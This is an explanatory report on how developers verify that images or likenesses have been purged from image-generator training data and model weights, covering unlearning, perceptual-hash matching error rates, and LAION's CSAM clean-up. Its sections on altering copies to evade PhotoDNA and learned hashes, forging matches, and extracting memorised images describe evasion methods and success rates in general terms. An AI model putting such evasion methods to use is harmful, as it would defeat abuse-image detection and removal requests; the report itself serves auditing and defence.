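# Verifying that specific images or likenesses have been removed from AI training data and model weights

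## What it means to purge an image from a dataset and a model

Developers train image generators, programs that produce pictures from written descriptions, on very large collections of images from the public web. These collections include family snapshots, copyrighted artwork, medical records and sometimes material that is illegal to possess. A developer who agrees to remove an image must find and delete every copy in the training data and undo the image's effect on models it has already trained. To find the copies, developers use near-duplicate detection, an automatic search for files that show the same picture. To undo the effect on models, researchers have developed machine unlearning, a family of methods for removing the influence of chosen data from a trained model. *Machine Unlearning as Private Retroactive Algorithms* (2026) recounts that Cao and Yang introduced the idea in 2015, with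 the goal of producing a model that behaves as if it had been trained from scratch without the deleted data. According to *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026), most of the early work responded to privacy rules such as the European Union's "right to be forgotten".

Suppose a woman learns that a photograph of her, which a friend once posted from a party, is in the training set of an image generator. She asks the company to remove it. The set holds billions of images, and forty of them are altered copies of her photograph: a thumbnail, a crop of her face, a mirrored version, one with a website's logo in the corner, and so on. Some weeks later the company replies that it has purged the photograph. The reply could mean any of four things:

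1. Every copy is gone from the data (the data claim).
2. The model's weights, the numbers that training sets, are as if the copies had never been there (the weights claim).
3. The model will not reproduce the photograph (the reproduction claim).
4. The model cannot depict the woman (the likeness claim).

Which one she needs depends on why she wrote. If she objects that nobody asked her consent to train on the picture, blocking certain outputs may not address her complaint. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) makes this point about deletion requests in general. Removing the picture from the dataset will not help much if she fears that strangers will generate pictures of her.

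### A training set of links and captions

Some of the best-known public training sets for image generators contain no images. LAION, a German non-profit, released LAION-5B, parts of which were used to train Stable Diffusion and other well-known generators. LAION's *Questions, answered* describes its datasets as lists of web addresses, each with the text that accompanied the picture on its page. LAION downloaded the pictures to score how well they matched the text, then discarded them. Anyone training on the set has to download the pictures again from those addresses.

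*A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson et al., 2025) traces how images reach models through DataComp CommonPool, a similar dataset from 2023 with 12.8 billion image-text pairs. Somebody uploads an image to a website, and Common Crawl, a non-profit that archives the web, saves the page. The dataset's makers extract image addresses and captions into a table, and users download the images and train models on them. By the time of the study, users had downloaded the DataComp datasets about 2.2 million times.

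"The data" in the data claim therefore refers to several things held by different parties. On a valid request, LAION removes an entry from the repositories it controls and from future releases, but it cannot remove the entry from old releases that circulate through file-sharing networks. When it published a cleaned LAION-5B with 5.5 billion pairs, LAION (2024) urged holders of the old version to switch to the new one or delete the removed entries themselves. Deleting an entry does not delete a picture that a developer has already downloaded. Taking the photograph off the friend's page breaks the link for later downloaders, but anyone who has already downloaded the file keeps it.

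The woman also has to know that her photograph is in the dataset, and Hong and colleagues raise this objection to opt-outs generally. She can only report the copies she finds, and the forty copies are at forty different addresses, under captions that may never name her. An ordinary file fingerprint won't connect them, because resizing a picture is enough to change it. The company has to compare the pictures themselves, usually through perceptual hashes, which are short codes that come out similar for similar-looking pictures. At this scale, even a decent automatic detector misses a lot. CommonPool's download program blurs faces by default, but Hong and colleagues estimate that its face detector missed at least 100 million images of real human faces.

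### What training does to the weights

Diffusion models are now the dominant kind of image generator. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes them as a fixed process that gradually turns data into noise, paired with a learned process that turns noise back into data.

*Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023) calls diffusion models "nothing more than image denoisers". In each training step, the program takes a training picture x, draws random noise ε, and mixes the two into √a·x + √(1−a)·ε. The number a sets the strength of the noise, from 1 for the clean picture down to 0 for pure noise. The model receives the mixture, the noise level and usually the caption, and outputs a guess at ε. The program changes the model slightly to reduce the squared difference between the guess and the true noise, then moves on to other pictures. To generate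 an image, the system starts from pure noise and applies the model repeatedly, removing a little noise each time, with the user's text as a guide.

Training changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. The version of Stable Diffusion that Nasr and colleagues examined has 890 million weights, and its developers trained it on 160 million images. That is between five and six weights per image, while a single image of 512 by 512 pixels in three colours consists of 786,432 numbers. The weights therefore cannot store a copy of every training image. Each image changes many weights slightly, and millions of other images change those same weights.

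This is why deleting all forty copies of the photograph from the company's disks would not change a finished model's weights. The training program used the photograph to adjust the weights, and the resulting file keeps no link to the photograph. Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, note that someone who can only query a model can often recover some of what it learned, for example through membership inference, a statistical test of whether a given item was in the training data. The company also cannot find the photograph among the weights and delete it. Bogen and colleagues stress the contrast with a database, where each record has its own place and an operator can delete it alone.

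### Memorising a photograph and depicting a person

A model's weights can hold some of its training pictures, but not all of them. Memorisation is a model's capacity to reproduce a particular training item closely, and extraction means getting the model to output such a copy. Nasr and colleagues count an image as a copy if its pixel difference from a training image, on a scale from 0 to 1, falls below a set threshold. When given the name of the evangelist Ann Graham Lotz, Stable Diffusion produced a picture at a distance of 0.031 from a photograph of her in its training set. When asked for a photograph of Barack Obama, it produced a recognisable picture of him, but the nearest training images were more than 0.3 away. By their definition the Lotz picture is memorised and the Obama picture is not, though they add that new, recognisable pictures of a person can still harm that person's privacy.

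The reproduction claim is about cases like the Lotz photograph, and the likeness claim also covers Obama. For the woman at the party, the difference between the two claims depends on whether the data contains other pictures of her. The model's ability to draw her probably depends on that one photograph if the forty copies are the only pictures of her, but it doesn't if two hundred others remain.

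Having forty copies of the party photograph makes memorisation more likely. Nasr and colleagues focused their search on duplicated images because earlier work had found them orders of magnitude more likely to be memorised than images that occur once. The copies also make the effect of any single one hard to detect. Triantafillou and colleagues restate Feldman's memorisation score for models that label images, which is the probability that a model labels an item correctly when the item was in its training data, minus the probability when it was not. An analogous comparison for the party photograph would show almost no difference if one copy were left out, since thirty-nine others would remain, but might show a large difference if all forty were left out.

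Even without duplicates, a typical output may depend very little on any one source. Dai and Gifford (2026), in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, built 24 image generators out of separately trained parts, using training sets of 256 to 162,770 images. They could then remove every part that had been exposed to a given image, person or artist and generate the same picture again. The larger the training set, the less the picture changed, even when they left out all images of one person. Their largest set is tens of thousands of times smaller than LAION-5B, and the result applies to ordinary outputs, not the exceptional ones that a model has memorised. Still, it suggests that a generated face resembling the woman is weak evidence that her photograph was in the data.

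### Retraining as the standard

The company can make the weights claim true by discarding the model, deleting the forty copies (the forget set) and training a new model in the same way on everything else (the retain set). Researchers judge unlearning against such a model, which is a never-trained reference. The initial weights and the order of the pictures are random, so two training runs on the same data end in different weights. "As if the copies had never been there" therefore means that the company's model is as likely to have come out of retraining as any model that retraining actually produces, not that its weights equal one particular set.

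Exact unlearning fully meets that standard, and its simplest form is retraining from scratch. Approximate unlearning alters the existing weights to bring the model close to one never trained on the removed data, with much less computation. Some approximate methods, called certified, have a proven bound on how far the result can differ from that reference model, while many others are supported only by experiments.

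Developers settle for less than full retraining because of its cost. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) calls retraining upon every request impractical, and Bogen and colleagues describe the expense as often prohibitive for today's largest models. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025) describes SISA, an exact method that requires less retraining. The developer divides the data into shards and trains a separate component on each, so a deletion requires retraining only the component whose shard held the item. Using fewer shards means more retraining per deletion, but *SoK* (2026) points out that using many increases the overall burden of training and storage.

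Near-duplicates remove most of the remaining saving. If forty copies are scattered at random over twenty shards, on average about seventeen shards will contain at least one, so the company has to retrain seventeen of its twenty components. It could avoid this by grouping the copies into the same shard, but it would have to find them before training. A company that trained its model in the usual way cannot adopt the scheme afterwards. Exact methods typically require a particular training procedure, which, according to *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026), rules them out for foundation models (large general-purpose models that others build on) that have already been trained.

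Even full retraining is exact only with respect to the company's list of images. If its matching software finds thirty-one of the forty copies of the woman's photograph, retraining without those thirty-one meets the definition of exact unlearning, but the new model is still trained on the other nine. Triantafillou and colleagues propose separate terms for the two goals being confused here. They use "untraining" for reversing the effect of the listed examples, and "unlearning", in a narrower sense than usual, for removing everything those examples represent, listed or not. They cite experiments by Goel and colleagues on corrupted training data, in which methods built for a complete list failed catastrophically when the list covered only part of the corruption. A company that misses a copy is in the same position, although the experiments did not involve copies of photographs.

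### How the four claims come apart

If a company wipes its disks but keeps running the old model, only its claim about the data is true. A company can also easily retrain without any of the forty copies, which makes its claim about the weights true, but keep a backup of the old training set that could be used for the next model.

The company can also leave the model alone and add a filter that blocks any output resembling the photograph. If the filter works, users of the service never see the photograph, but the weights are unchanged. Bogen and colleagues call this suppression and insist on distinguishing it from removal. The reproduction claim then holds for the service but not for the model, because anyone who obtains the weights can run them without the filter. The filter also has to recognise what it blocks, so the company may need to keep the photograph or something derived from it,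 which is hard to reconcile with the data claim.

The weights claim can be true while the reproduction claim is false, though this is presumably rarer. Suppose the friend took two photographs half a second apart, and the second stayed in the data because nobody counted it as the same picture. A model properly retrained without the first might then produce an image that the woman could not tell from the photograph she complained about.

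A likeness is far harder to keep out of a model. Bogen and colleagues cite CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. Its data contain no unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse, but they do contain personal snapshots from places like Disney World, and the prompt "Mickey Mouse" still produces a recognisable Mickey. Other guests' pictures from the party could likewise let the company's model depict the woman. If the retain set has enough pictures of her, the never-trained reference can depict her, so a model altered so that it cannot would differ from the reference. The company then cannot satisfy both the weights claim and the likeness claim. To meet the likeness claim through the data instead, the company would have to decide which pictures count as hers. Bogen and colleagues ask whether such a set should include family photographs with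 other people in them, or shots where the person is only in the background, and they find no obvious cutoff.

Concept erasure changes a generator so that it no longer depicts a named object, style or person. It directly addresses the likeness claim but leaves the copies on the disk. A model that cannot depict the woman at all cannot reproduce a photograph of her, but a tester would probably ask for her by name, and a training picture captioned "summer party" might still come out in response to those words.

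### What a test can refute and what it can confirm

The auditor who checks the company's reply may have black-box or white-box access. With black-box access, the auditor can only send requests to the system and see the pictures that come back. With white-box access, the auditor can also run the model directly, inspect its weights, and control the random noise from which it starts. Neither kind of access includes the training data, so neither can establish whether the photograph was removed from the dataset. Inspecting the weights alone can't establish whether it was removed from the model either, because no identifiable group of weights corresponds to the photograph. The auditor needs a comparison, ideally with a model that was never trained on the photograph, but producing that model takes as much computation as the retraining the provider was trying to avoid.

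Most of the available tests can refute a claim of removal but cannot confirm it. A single prompt that brings back the party photograph disproves the reproduction claim, but generating 10,000 pictures without a copy is much weaker evidence that the claim is true. If each picture had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being a copy, an auditor who generated 10,000 would still see none about 37 per cent of the time. At the usual 95 per cent confidence, a run of 10,000 with no copies is compatible with a rate of up to about 3 in 10,000, or some 300 copies in the next million pictures. This calculation covers only the prompts that the auditor tried. Likewise, finding one surviving copy in the dataset refutes the data claim, but an empty result shows only that this search found no copy at the match threshold it used.

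Sarmasarkar and colleagues' audit yields a lower bound on the gap between an unlearned model and one trained without the forget set. A high bound is direct evidence of poor removal, but a low one means only that the audit failed to disprove the claim of removal. A stronger audit might still disprove it.

A recognisable new picture of the woman disproves the likeness claim but not the weights claim, because a model that never trained on the photograph might also generate one. Evidence for the weights claim has to come from how the provider made the model. It could be a trustworthy record of a retraining run and its training data, or a proof about the unlearning method together with grounds to believe that the provider ran it. Neither kind of evidence would reveal the nine copies that the matching software missed.

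## Tests of how well image matching finds copies

The company can delete only the copies that its matching software finds. How many of the forty it finds depends on how the software computes each picture's code and how far apart two codes can be and still count as a match.

### From a picture to a code

An ordinary file fingerprint is a cryptographic hash, a fixed-length code that changes completely when a single bit of the file changes. Files with the same cryptographic hash are, for practical purposes, always identical, so searching by it produces almost no false matches. But the search finds only exact copies, so it would miss all forty altered copies of the party photograph.

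Perceptual hashes tolerate small changes to an image. The best known is PhotoDNA, which Microsoft and the computer scientist Hany Farid developed in 2009. Online platforms use it to find known images of child sexual abuse. Microsoft has never published the algorithm, but *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA* (Steinebach, 2024) reconstructs a likely version from public descriptions. PhotoDNA first shrinks the picture to 26 by 26 grey pixels and divides the result into 36 overlapping squares. For each square, it separately adds up the rises and the falls in brightness, both horizontally and vertically. That gives four numbers per square, or 144 numbers between 0 and 255 for the whole picture. Compressing or resizing a photograph barely affects these numbers, because the first step removes fine detail.

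Meta's PDQ reduces a picture to 256 bits that record its coarse pattern of light and dark (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026, *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*). Apple's NeuralHash uses a neural network to produce 96 bits. In 2021 Apple proposed using it to check customers' photographs against known abuse images, but withdrew the proposal after criticism.

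To compare two PhotoDNA codes x and y, the software usually computes the Euclidean distance d = √((x₁ − y₁)² + … + (x₁₄₄ − y₁₄₄)²). For codes made of bits, the distance is the number of positions where they differ. The operator chooses a match threshold T, and the software treats two pictures as the same when d is at most T. Raising T catches more of the heavily altered copies, but also matches more unrelated pictures with nearby codes. If some copies are farther from the original than some unrelated pictures are, no value of T can catch every copy without also matching an unrelated picture.

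*FineVision* (2025), which describes an open training set for models that handle pictures and text, has examples of both false matches and missed copies. It flagged pairs that scored at least 0.95 on a similarity scale. Charts drawn from one template with different numbers scored just above that threshold, and matching hand drawings scored just below it.

### Codes that a network learns

Newer systems learn the code from examples of copying. In *A Self-Supervised Descriptor for Image Copy Detection*, Pizzi, Dutta Roy and colleagues (2022) present SSCD, a neural network from Meta that turns a picture into a list of 512 numbers, called an embedding. They count two images as copies only if both come from the same two-dimensional source. During training, a program makes two altered versions of each picture, with changes such as cropping, blurring and added text. It then adjusts the network so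 that versions of the same picture get similar embeddings and versions of different pictures get dissimilar ones. A second part of the training objective pushes each picture's embedding away from its nearest neighbour among the other pictures. This spreads the embeddings evenly, so that one similarity threshold works about equally well for all kinds of picture.

Pizzi and colleagues tested SSCD on a benchmark with a million reference images and 50,000 queries, of which 10,000 were true copies. They scored each system out of 100 for how well it found copies without false matches under a single threshold. SSCD scored 56.8, and the general-purpose network they developed it from scored 13.1 after training on the same pictures. SSCD still has trouble when the copy fills only a small part of a collage, and it may treat photographs of the same landmark by different people as copies.

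In *MONET*, Aubin, Quintana and colleagues (2026) describe a training set of 103.8 million pictures. To remove duplicates, they first deleted repeated web addresses and used pHash, an older perceptual hash, to find copies that differed only in compression or scale. This removed about 21.6 million entries. pHash records only the coarsest pattern in a picture, so the hash of a flipped or cropped copy can differ from the original's as much as an unrelated picture's does. They then ran SSCD on the remaining 117 million or so pictures and removed another 5.22 million that pHash had missed.

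Aubin and colleagues used a similarity threshold of 0.75, which SSCD's makers recommend because about 90 per cent of the pairs it flags on their benchmark are true copies. They also looked through pairs that scored above and below the threshold. The 90 per cent figure measures precision, the share of flagged pairs that are correct. Measuring how many copies the software missed requires examining pairs that it did not flag.

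*Dataset Collections* (2026), a study of 3D medical images, checked its matching software against 5,000 hand-labelled pairs, sampled separately from inside and outside the match threshold. Of the sampled pairs, 99 per cent of those inside the threshold were true duplicates, as were about a quarter of those outside it. Each pair consisted of an image and its closest candidate, where a duplicate is most likely, so that quarter is not the share of all duplicates that the software missed. Even so, the software missed many duplicates. Most of these were just past the threshold, but 8 per cent of the sampled pairs at three times the threshold distance or more were also duplicates.

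### What PhotoDNA and NeuralHash missed

In *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions* (USENIX Security 2026), Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel measured both kinds of error on 202,599 photographs of celebrities' faces. They hashed every photograph, compared every pair, and judged by eye whether the matches were right. At least 4,629 photographs were identical or very similar to another in the set and should have matched it.

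With a threshold of 150, PhotoDNA missed 24.1 per cent of the similar pictures and made one false match. At 175 it missed 17.8 per cent and made 32 false matches. NeuralHash missed 64.7 per cent and made 12 false matches, but only pairs with all 96 bits equal counted as matches. Apple's design also accepted near matches, which would have lowered the miss rate and added false matches. Apple reproduced the NeuralHash results, and according to the paper, the PhotoDNA results apply to the version now in use.

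An earlier test by Steinebach found far lower miss rates. He used a program to alter 2,000 pictures and compared each result with the original. For compressed and resized copies, PhotoDNA missed about 1.3 per cent at a threshold of 150 and 0.45 per cent at 175. He found no false matches at either setting and called the range between them a good compromise. PhotoDNA did worse on some other common edits, and he warned that his tests were minimal compared with practical use.

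Much of the gap comes from what each test counted as a copy. Steinebach's copies all came from the original photograph. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel relied on similar pictures already in the celebrity set, some of them identical, some the same photograph with a different colour filter, and some separate photographs in a very close pose. A separate photograph is not a copy in Pizzi and colleagues' sense, so a hash that gives it a different code has not missed a copy. The miss rate for true copies alone could therefore be a good deal lower than 17.8 per cent.

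It could also be higher for copies on the open web. The 4,629 figure is a minimum, so some similar pictures may not have been found at all. The celebrity photographs are mostly frontal portraits, whereas the copies of the party photograph include a crop and one with a logo. Steinebach's figure is a fair guide to copies that a website has only compressed or resized, but it is too optimistic for a mixed collection of copies.

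Kazempourradi and colleagues ran a test closer to that mixed case. They altered product photographs in many ways and searched for the originals among up to 98,985 pictures, with thresholds that allowed about one false match per ten million comparisons. The best copy detectors found up to 75.5 per cent of the altered pictures, but a company might not be allowed to use them, because their developers trained them on data licensed only for non-commercial use. The best method without that restriction, a general-purpose network called DINOv2, found 65.0 per cent. PhotoDNA cannot be used for the party photograph, because Microsoft licenses it only for child-safety work.

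### Forty copies of one photograph

If matching misses 17.8 per cent of copies, about 7 of the woman's 40 stay in the dataset. If matching catches or misses each copy independently of the others, the chance of catching all 40 is 0.822⁴⁰, or about 0.04 per cent. The table shows the same calculation for the other tests.

| Test | Missed | Copies left out of 40, on average | Chance of catching all 40, if misses were independent |
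|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoDNA at 175, compressed or resized copies (Steinebach) | 0.45% | 0.2 | 83% |
| PhotoDNA at 175, similar faces (Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel) | 17.8% | 7.1 | 0.04% |
| PhotoDNA at 150, similar faces (Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel) | 24.1% | 9.6 | 0.002% |
| Best copy detector, altered pictures (Kazempourradi and colleagues) | 24.5% | 9.8 | 0.001% |
| DINOv2, altered pictures (Kazempourradi and colleagues) | 35.0% | 14 | below 0.0001% |

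A removal claim needs a much lower miss rate than most other uses of matching. With forty copies, a miss rate of 1 per cent would leave a one-in-three chance that at least one remains. To be 95 per cent sure of catching all forty, the company would need a miss rate of about 0.13 per cent. Both calculations assume that each copy is missed independently of the others.

Misses tend to cluster by source picture. Kazempourradi and colleagues note that searches for altered copies of the same picture succeed or fail together far more often than independent searches would, so their statistics treat each source picture as the unit. Steinebach's results fit this pattern. At a threshold of 175, PhotoDNA missed exactly 9 of the 2,000 pictures in each of seven tests of compression and resizing. Independent misses would have made the count vary from test to test, so PhotoDNA probably missed the same nine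 pictures each time, because some pictures have codes that shift easily.

Copies also share their alterations. If one website flips the party photograph left to right and ten others copy the flipped version, a hash that cannot match flipped images misses all eleven.

Dependence between misses changes how missed copies are distributed across photographs, but not their average number. In the extreme case, the software finds either every copy of a photograph or none. At a miss rate of 17.8 per cent, 82.2 per cent of people who ask for removal would then have all forty copies removed, and the others would have none removed. The true chance of complete removal lies between 0.04 and 82.2 per cent, and a miss rate averaged over many photographs cannot narrow that range for this particular photograph.

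Repeating the search doesn't help either. The same hash at the same threshold always returns the same results, so an auditor who reruns the company's search will miss the same copies. A different kind of matcher is more useful, as the extra 5.22 million duplicates in MONET suggest. The company could also search again using each copy it has found, since a mirrored copy with a logo may be too far from the original to match but close to another mirrored copy. Each such step moves the search further from the original, which makes false matches more likely.

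### Why false matches grow with scale

At a threshold of 175, the test found 32 false matches among 202,599 photographs. It compared every photograph with every other, which took about 20.5 billion comparisons (202,599 × 202,598 ÷ 2), so the rate was about one false match per 640 million comparisons. Each comparison is another chance for two unrelated pictures to have nearby codes, so the expected number of false matches is this rate times the number of comparisons. When a developer compares a whole dataset with itself, doubling its size roughly quadruples the number of pairs and therefore the number of false matches, and the share of pictures with a false match roughly doubles.

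Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel estimate how false matches increase with the size of the image set. They first calculate how long a code with evenly distributed and independent bits would be if it produced as many false matches as they observed. PhotoDNA's code has 1,152 bits, but for faces at a threshold of 175 it produces about as many false matches as an ideal code of 29 bits. From this they estimate that 0.16 per cent of pictures would have a false match in a set of 1 million, 1.6 per cent in a set of 10 million and 16.1 per cent in a set of 100 million. At a threshold of 150, the estimate for 100 million is 0.51 per cent, but it is based on a single false match.

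The woman's request needs far fewer comparisons, because the company compares one photograph with the dataset instead of comparing the dataset with itself. For a set of five billion pictures, the rates for faces imply about eight false matches per request at a threshold of 175, and about one for every four requests at 150. An employee can check eight pictures in a minute, but ten thousand requests at 175 would produce about 78,000 false matches. At the rate that Kazempourradi and colleagues allowed in their benchmark, a single request would produce about 500.

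The results behind these averages differ widely between kinds of picture. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found no false matches among 202,599 pictures without people. In Kazempourradi and colleagues' tests, most false matches came from near-copies in the product catalogue. False matches are therefore most likely among pictures that resemble each other, such as portraits with the same framing and lighting.

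It also matters whether a published error rate is per picture or per comparison. A 2023 report by the European Commission put PhotoDNA's false-match rate at no more than 1 in 50 billion. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel traced this figure to a 2019 report by Farid, which does not explain how he arrived at it. They compared it with their own rate of 0.001 per cent of pictures at a threshold of 150. Per comparison, the same result is one in 20.5 billion, which is much closer to the old figure. Someone planning a sweep needs the rate per comparison for the kind of picture in the dataset.

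### Copies that somebody altered on purpose

The error rates above come from ordinary alterations or natural resemblance. Someone who wants a copy to escape detection can instead look for a change that viewers hardly notice but that alters the image's code enough to prevent a match. Studies disagree somewhat on how easily this works. *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (2024) reported that PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash resist such changes fairly well, contrary to earlier work. *White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function* (Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, March 2026) concluded that PhotoDNA is unreliable against people who deliberately try to defeat it.

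*Double Down on Defense* (Sun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks on eight learned hashes, including NeuralHash and SSCD, with and without a defence. The white-box attacker knows the hash, the threshold and any defence, while the black-box attacker can only submit pictures and see how they score. Without the defence, the white-box attacker succeeded in 98.6 per cent of attempts on average and the black-box attacker in 20.6 per cent. With the defence, these averages fell to 11.8 and 1.3 per cent, respectively.

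The defence has two parts. In the first, called smoothing, the software adds random noise to both pictures, compares them, repeats this thousands of times and takes the majority result. The second, called hardening, slightly changes a picture before its owner publishes it, so that later copies match it more securely.

It is too late to harden the party photograph, which is already on forty web pages. The company could use smoothing alone, but this lowered the white-box average only to 43.8 per cent and the black-box average only to 18.0 per cent. Each decision in the tests took about 5,100 comparisons, so smoothing would also be too slow for billions of pictures, though the company could reserve it for a shortlist. The full defence also raised SSCD's miss rate for mild ordinary edits from 0.5 to 23.6 per cent. A dataset is full of such edits, so the defence could make a sweep worse even though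 it makes SSCD much harder to fool on purpose.

Smoothing also provides a certificate, a mathematical guarantee for a particular pair of pictures. If p is a lower bound on the probability that a noisy comparison finds a match, and σ is the strength of the noise, then no change to the copy smaller than the radius R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p) can turn the match into a non-match. Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. The guarantee holds however the attacker finds the change. The tests used σ = 0.1. When all 5,000 comparisons used to estimate p found a match, p was 0.9986 and R was 0.1 × 2.99, or about 0.3. That is the highest value the procedure could return, which explains why all eight hashes have nearly the same average radius.

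A radius of 0.3 is very small. Sun and colleagues measure the change to a picture as the square root of the summed squared differences in its 786,432 colour values, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The certificate therefore covers a change of one brightness step out of 255 in about 5,800 of those values. Saving a photograph again as a compressed file usually changes it by more. The attacks in the tests made changes over 130 times as large as the certified radius, so the certificate does not cover them. The fall to 11.8 per cent is experimental evidence about those attacks only, and a better attack might cause a larger fall.

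The certificate does not cover crops or rotations. Both move the picture's content to new positions, so the colour value of nearly every pixel changes even though a person sees the same photograph.

*CertPHash* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a new hash network. During training, a verification program computes how far any change within a set limit could move a picture's code, and training reduces that distance. After training, a certificate for a picture guarantees that no change within the limit can move its code past the threshold. In the strictest test on everyday photographs, an attacker could change every colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255, and Yang and colleagues certified all the test pictures. Those pictures measured only 64 by 64 pixels, and this certificate, too, does not cover crops or rotations, which Yang and colleagues tested only by experiment.

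CertPHash also offers a guarantee against forged matches, in which someone alters one picture so that its code matches another's. CertPHash could compute this guarantee only for a small network and 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits, and it certified about 95 per cent of them. The guarantee covers matches among the test images, within a limited range of changes, but not every picture a forger might start from.

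A guarantee against evasion is of little use without a low rate of false matches, because nobody can evade a matcher that matches every pair. Sun and colleagues tested eight hashes, including two versions of CertPHash, at the same threshold. One of those versions matched every pair of unrelated pictures they tried. Excluding that version raises the white-box average with the defence from 11.8 to 13.5 per cent.

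### Sweeping a dataset and scanning uploads

Most research on deliberate alteration is about upload scanning, where a platform checks each new picture against a list of forbidden ones. People who want to post a forbidden picture have a strong reason to alter it, and can try again if the scanner stops them. The people who reposted the party photograph resized it, cropped it or added a logo for reasons unrelated to avoiding detection, before the woman had asked anyone to remove anything. For a photograph like hers, the miss rates for ordinary alterations matter much more than the evasion rates.

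Illegal images are a partial exception. Someone who alters one to get it past an upload scanner leaves the altered copy on the web, where a crawler may collect it for a training set. If the developer then searches the set with the same hash the scanner used, the search will probably miss that copy too. The developer may also prefer not to find every copy, since a strict matching threshold finds fewer and reduces the work, and the developer can still truthfully report that it deleted every match.

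False matches do less harm in a sweep of training data than in upload scanning. When an upload scanner wrongly flags a private photograph, its owner may lose an account or be suspected of a serious crime, so platforms need strict thresholds and human review. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel cite Meta's report that 0.12 per cent of its flags in 2024 were wrong after appeals. A false match in a sweep only removes one picture from a training set of billions. Even the 78,000 false matches from ten thousand requests would be less than 0.002 per cent of five billion pictures. A developer can therefore use a much looser threshold than a platform can, and one who bases a removal claim on a threshold chosen for upload scanning accepts missed copies for little benefit.

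Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel loosened the threshold no further than 225 because false matches increased dramatically beyond it. The pictures wrongly removed would mostly be ones that resemble one another, such as portraits, so the dataset could lose more of some kinds of picture than others. Every false match also joins the forget set, so the developer would remove the influence of pictures nobody had asked it to remove.

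Forged matches are a more serious problem for a developer that deletes automatically. Yang and colleagues point out that an attacker can use them to get legitimate pictures filtered out. In a removal scheme, someone who wanted an artist's work or a news photograph out of a training set could submit a picture forged to match it, and the developer would delete the legitimate picture as a copy. An employee who compared the two pictures would normally notice that they differ, but no one can compare them when the developer holds only a code, either because the original is illegal to possess or because the person in it does not want to hand it over. In that case, the developer could ask for a second code from a hash of a different design and delete only pictures that match both, but it would miss every copy that either hash misses.

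## Clean-ups of published training sets

LAION-5B is the best-documented case of a published training set that its makers cleaned after outsiders searched it for unwanted images. LAION had filtered the set for illegal content before releasing it, but one of its engineers told a researcher that there was "no guarantee all of them are out", according to 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’ of Child Sexual Abuse*. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied harm on online platforms, reported that the dataset contained links to images of child sexual abuse.

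### How Stanford searched the dataset

In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, David Thiel (2023), the observatory's chief technologist, combined PhotoDNA, cryptographic hashes, nearest-neighbour search and machine-learning classifiers to find child sexual abuse material (CSAM). He explained the steps in an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*.

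Microsoft runs PhotoDNA as an online service. Thiel's team sent it web addresses, and the service fetched each picture and compared its code with the codes of known abuse images. It could recognise resized or compressed copies, but only if the link still worked. The researchers never viewed the pictures. They passed the matches to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, a charity permitted to view such material, which checked them for mistakes.

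Nearest-neighbour search found pictures that resembled the confirmed ones in theme. It could not identify abuse images by itself, but it supplied hundreds of thousands of candidates for PhotoDNA to check. The team also used a classifier from Thorn, a non-profit that builds detection tools, to estimate how likely a picture was to show abuse. Only the classifier could recognise images that no organisation had listed, and the Canadian Centre reviewed its top results.

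The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which collects reports of abuse material in the United States, provided cryptographic hashes of known images. Thiel compared these with existing file hashes for the pictures in LAION-5B. This comparison could identify a known image even if its link no longer worked, but only if the file was an exact copy.

The team examined more than 32 million entries, about 0.5 per cent of the dataset, according to The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023). They found 3,226 suspected abuse images, and outside reviewers validated 1,008 of them, as 404 Media reported in *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*. The other 2,218 may also have been real matches, because the Canadian Centre confirmed matches only "where possible", according to the Stanford Internet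 Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*.

### Why 1,008 was a minimum

About 30 per cent of the links Thiel checked no longer worked. If abuse images had disappeared at the same rate as everything else, the full number would be 1 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.4 times what he found. Thiel told Hendrix that abuse images probably disappear faster, and his gut feeling was that the true total could be two to five times what the team had found. Anyone who had downloaded LAION-5B earlier could still hold images that nobody could check in late 2023.

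The team also left most of the dataset unexamined. The PhotoDNA service accepted five requests a second by default, so checking all 5.85 billion entries would have taken 37 years. The researchers therefore began with the entries they thought most likely to be illegal. This made the search practical, but because the sample was not random, nobody can extrapolate the result to the whole dataset. If no organisation had listed an abuse image, the team could find it only by running it through the classifier.

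### What LAION removed

LAION took the dataset down on 19 December 2023 and released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August 2024. For the clean-up, the Canadian Centre supplied 14 million hashes, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, supplied 2.2 million, and Thiel supplied another 3,114. LAION says the first two lists cover the material known to those organisations as of July 2024. LAION could compare hashes without opening any links because it had computed cryptographic hashes of the dataset's pictures in early 2023, to stop anyone from inserting false images.

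The Canadian hashes matched 1,129 entries, the British ones 18 and Thiel's 1,714. Some entries matched more than one list, so the total was 2,236 distinct entries, including the 1,008 that Stanford had validated. LAION removed all 2,236. It also removed about 65 million entries that both its classifier and a keyword filter had marked as suspicious, and it published a stricter version that left out about 176 million. About 5.5 billion pairs remained.

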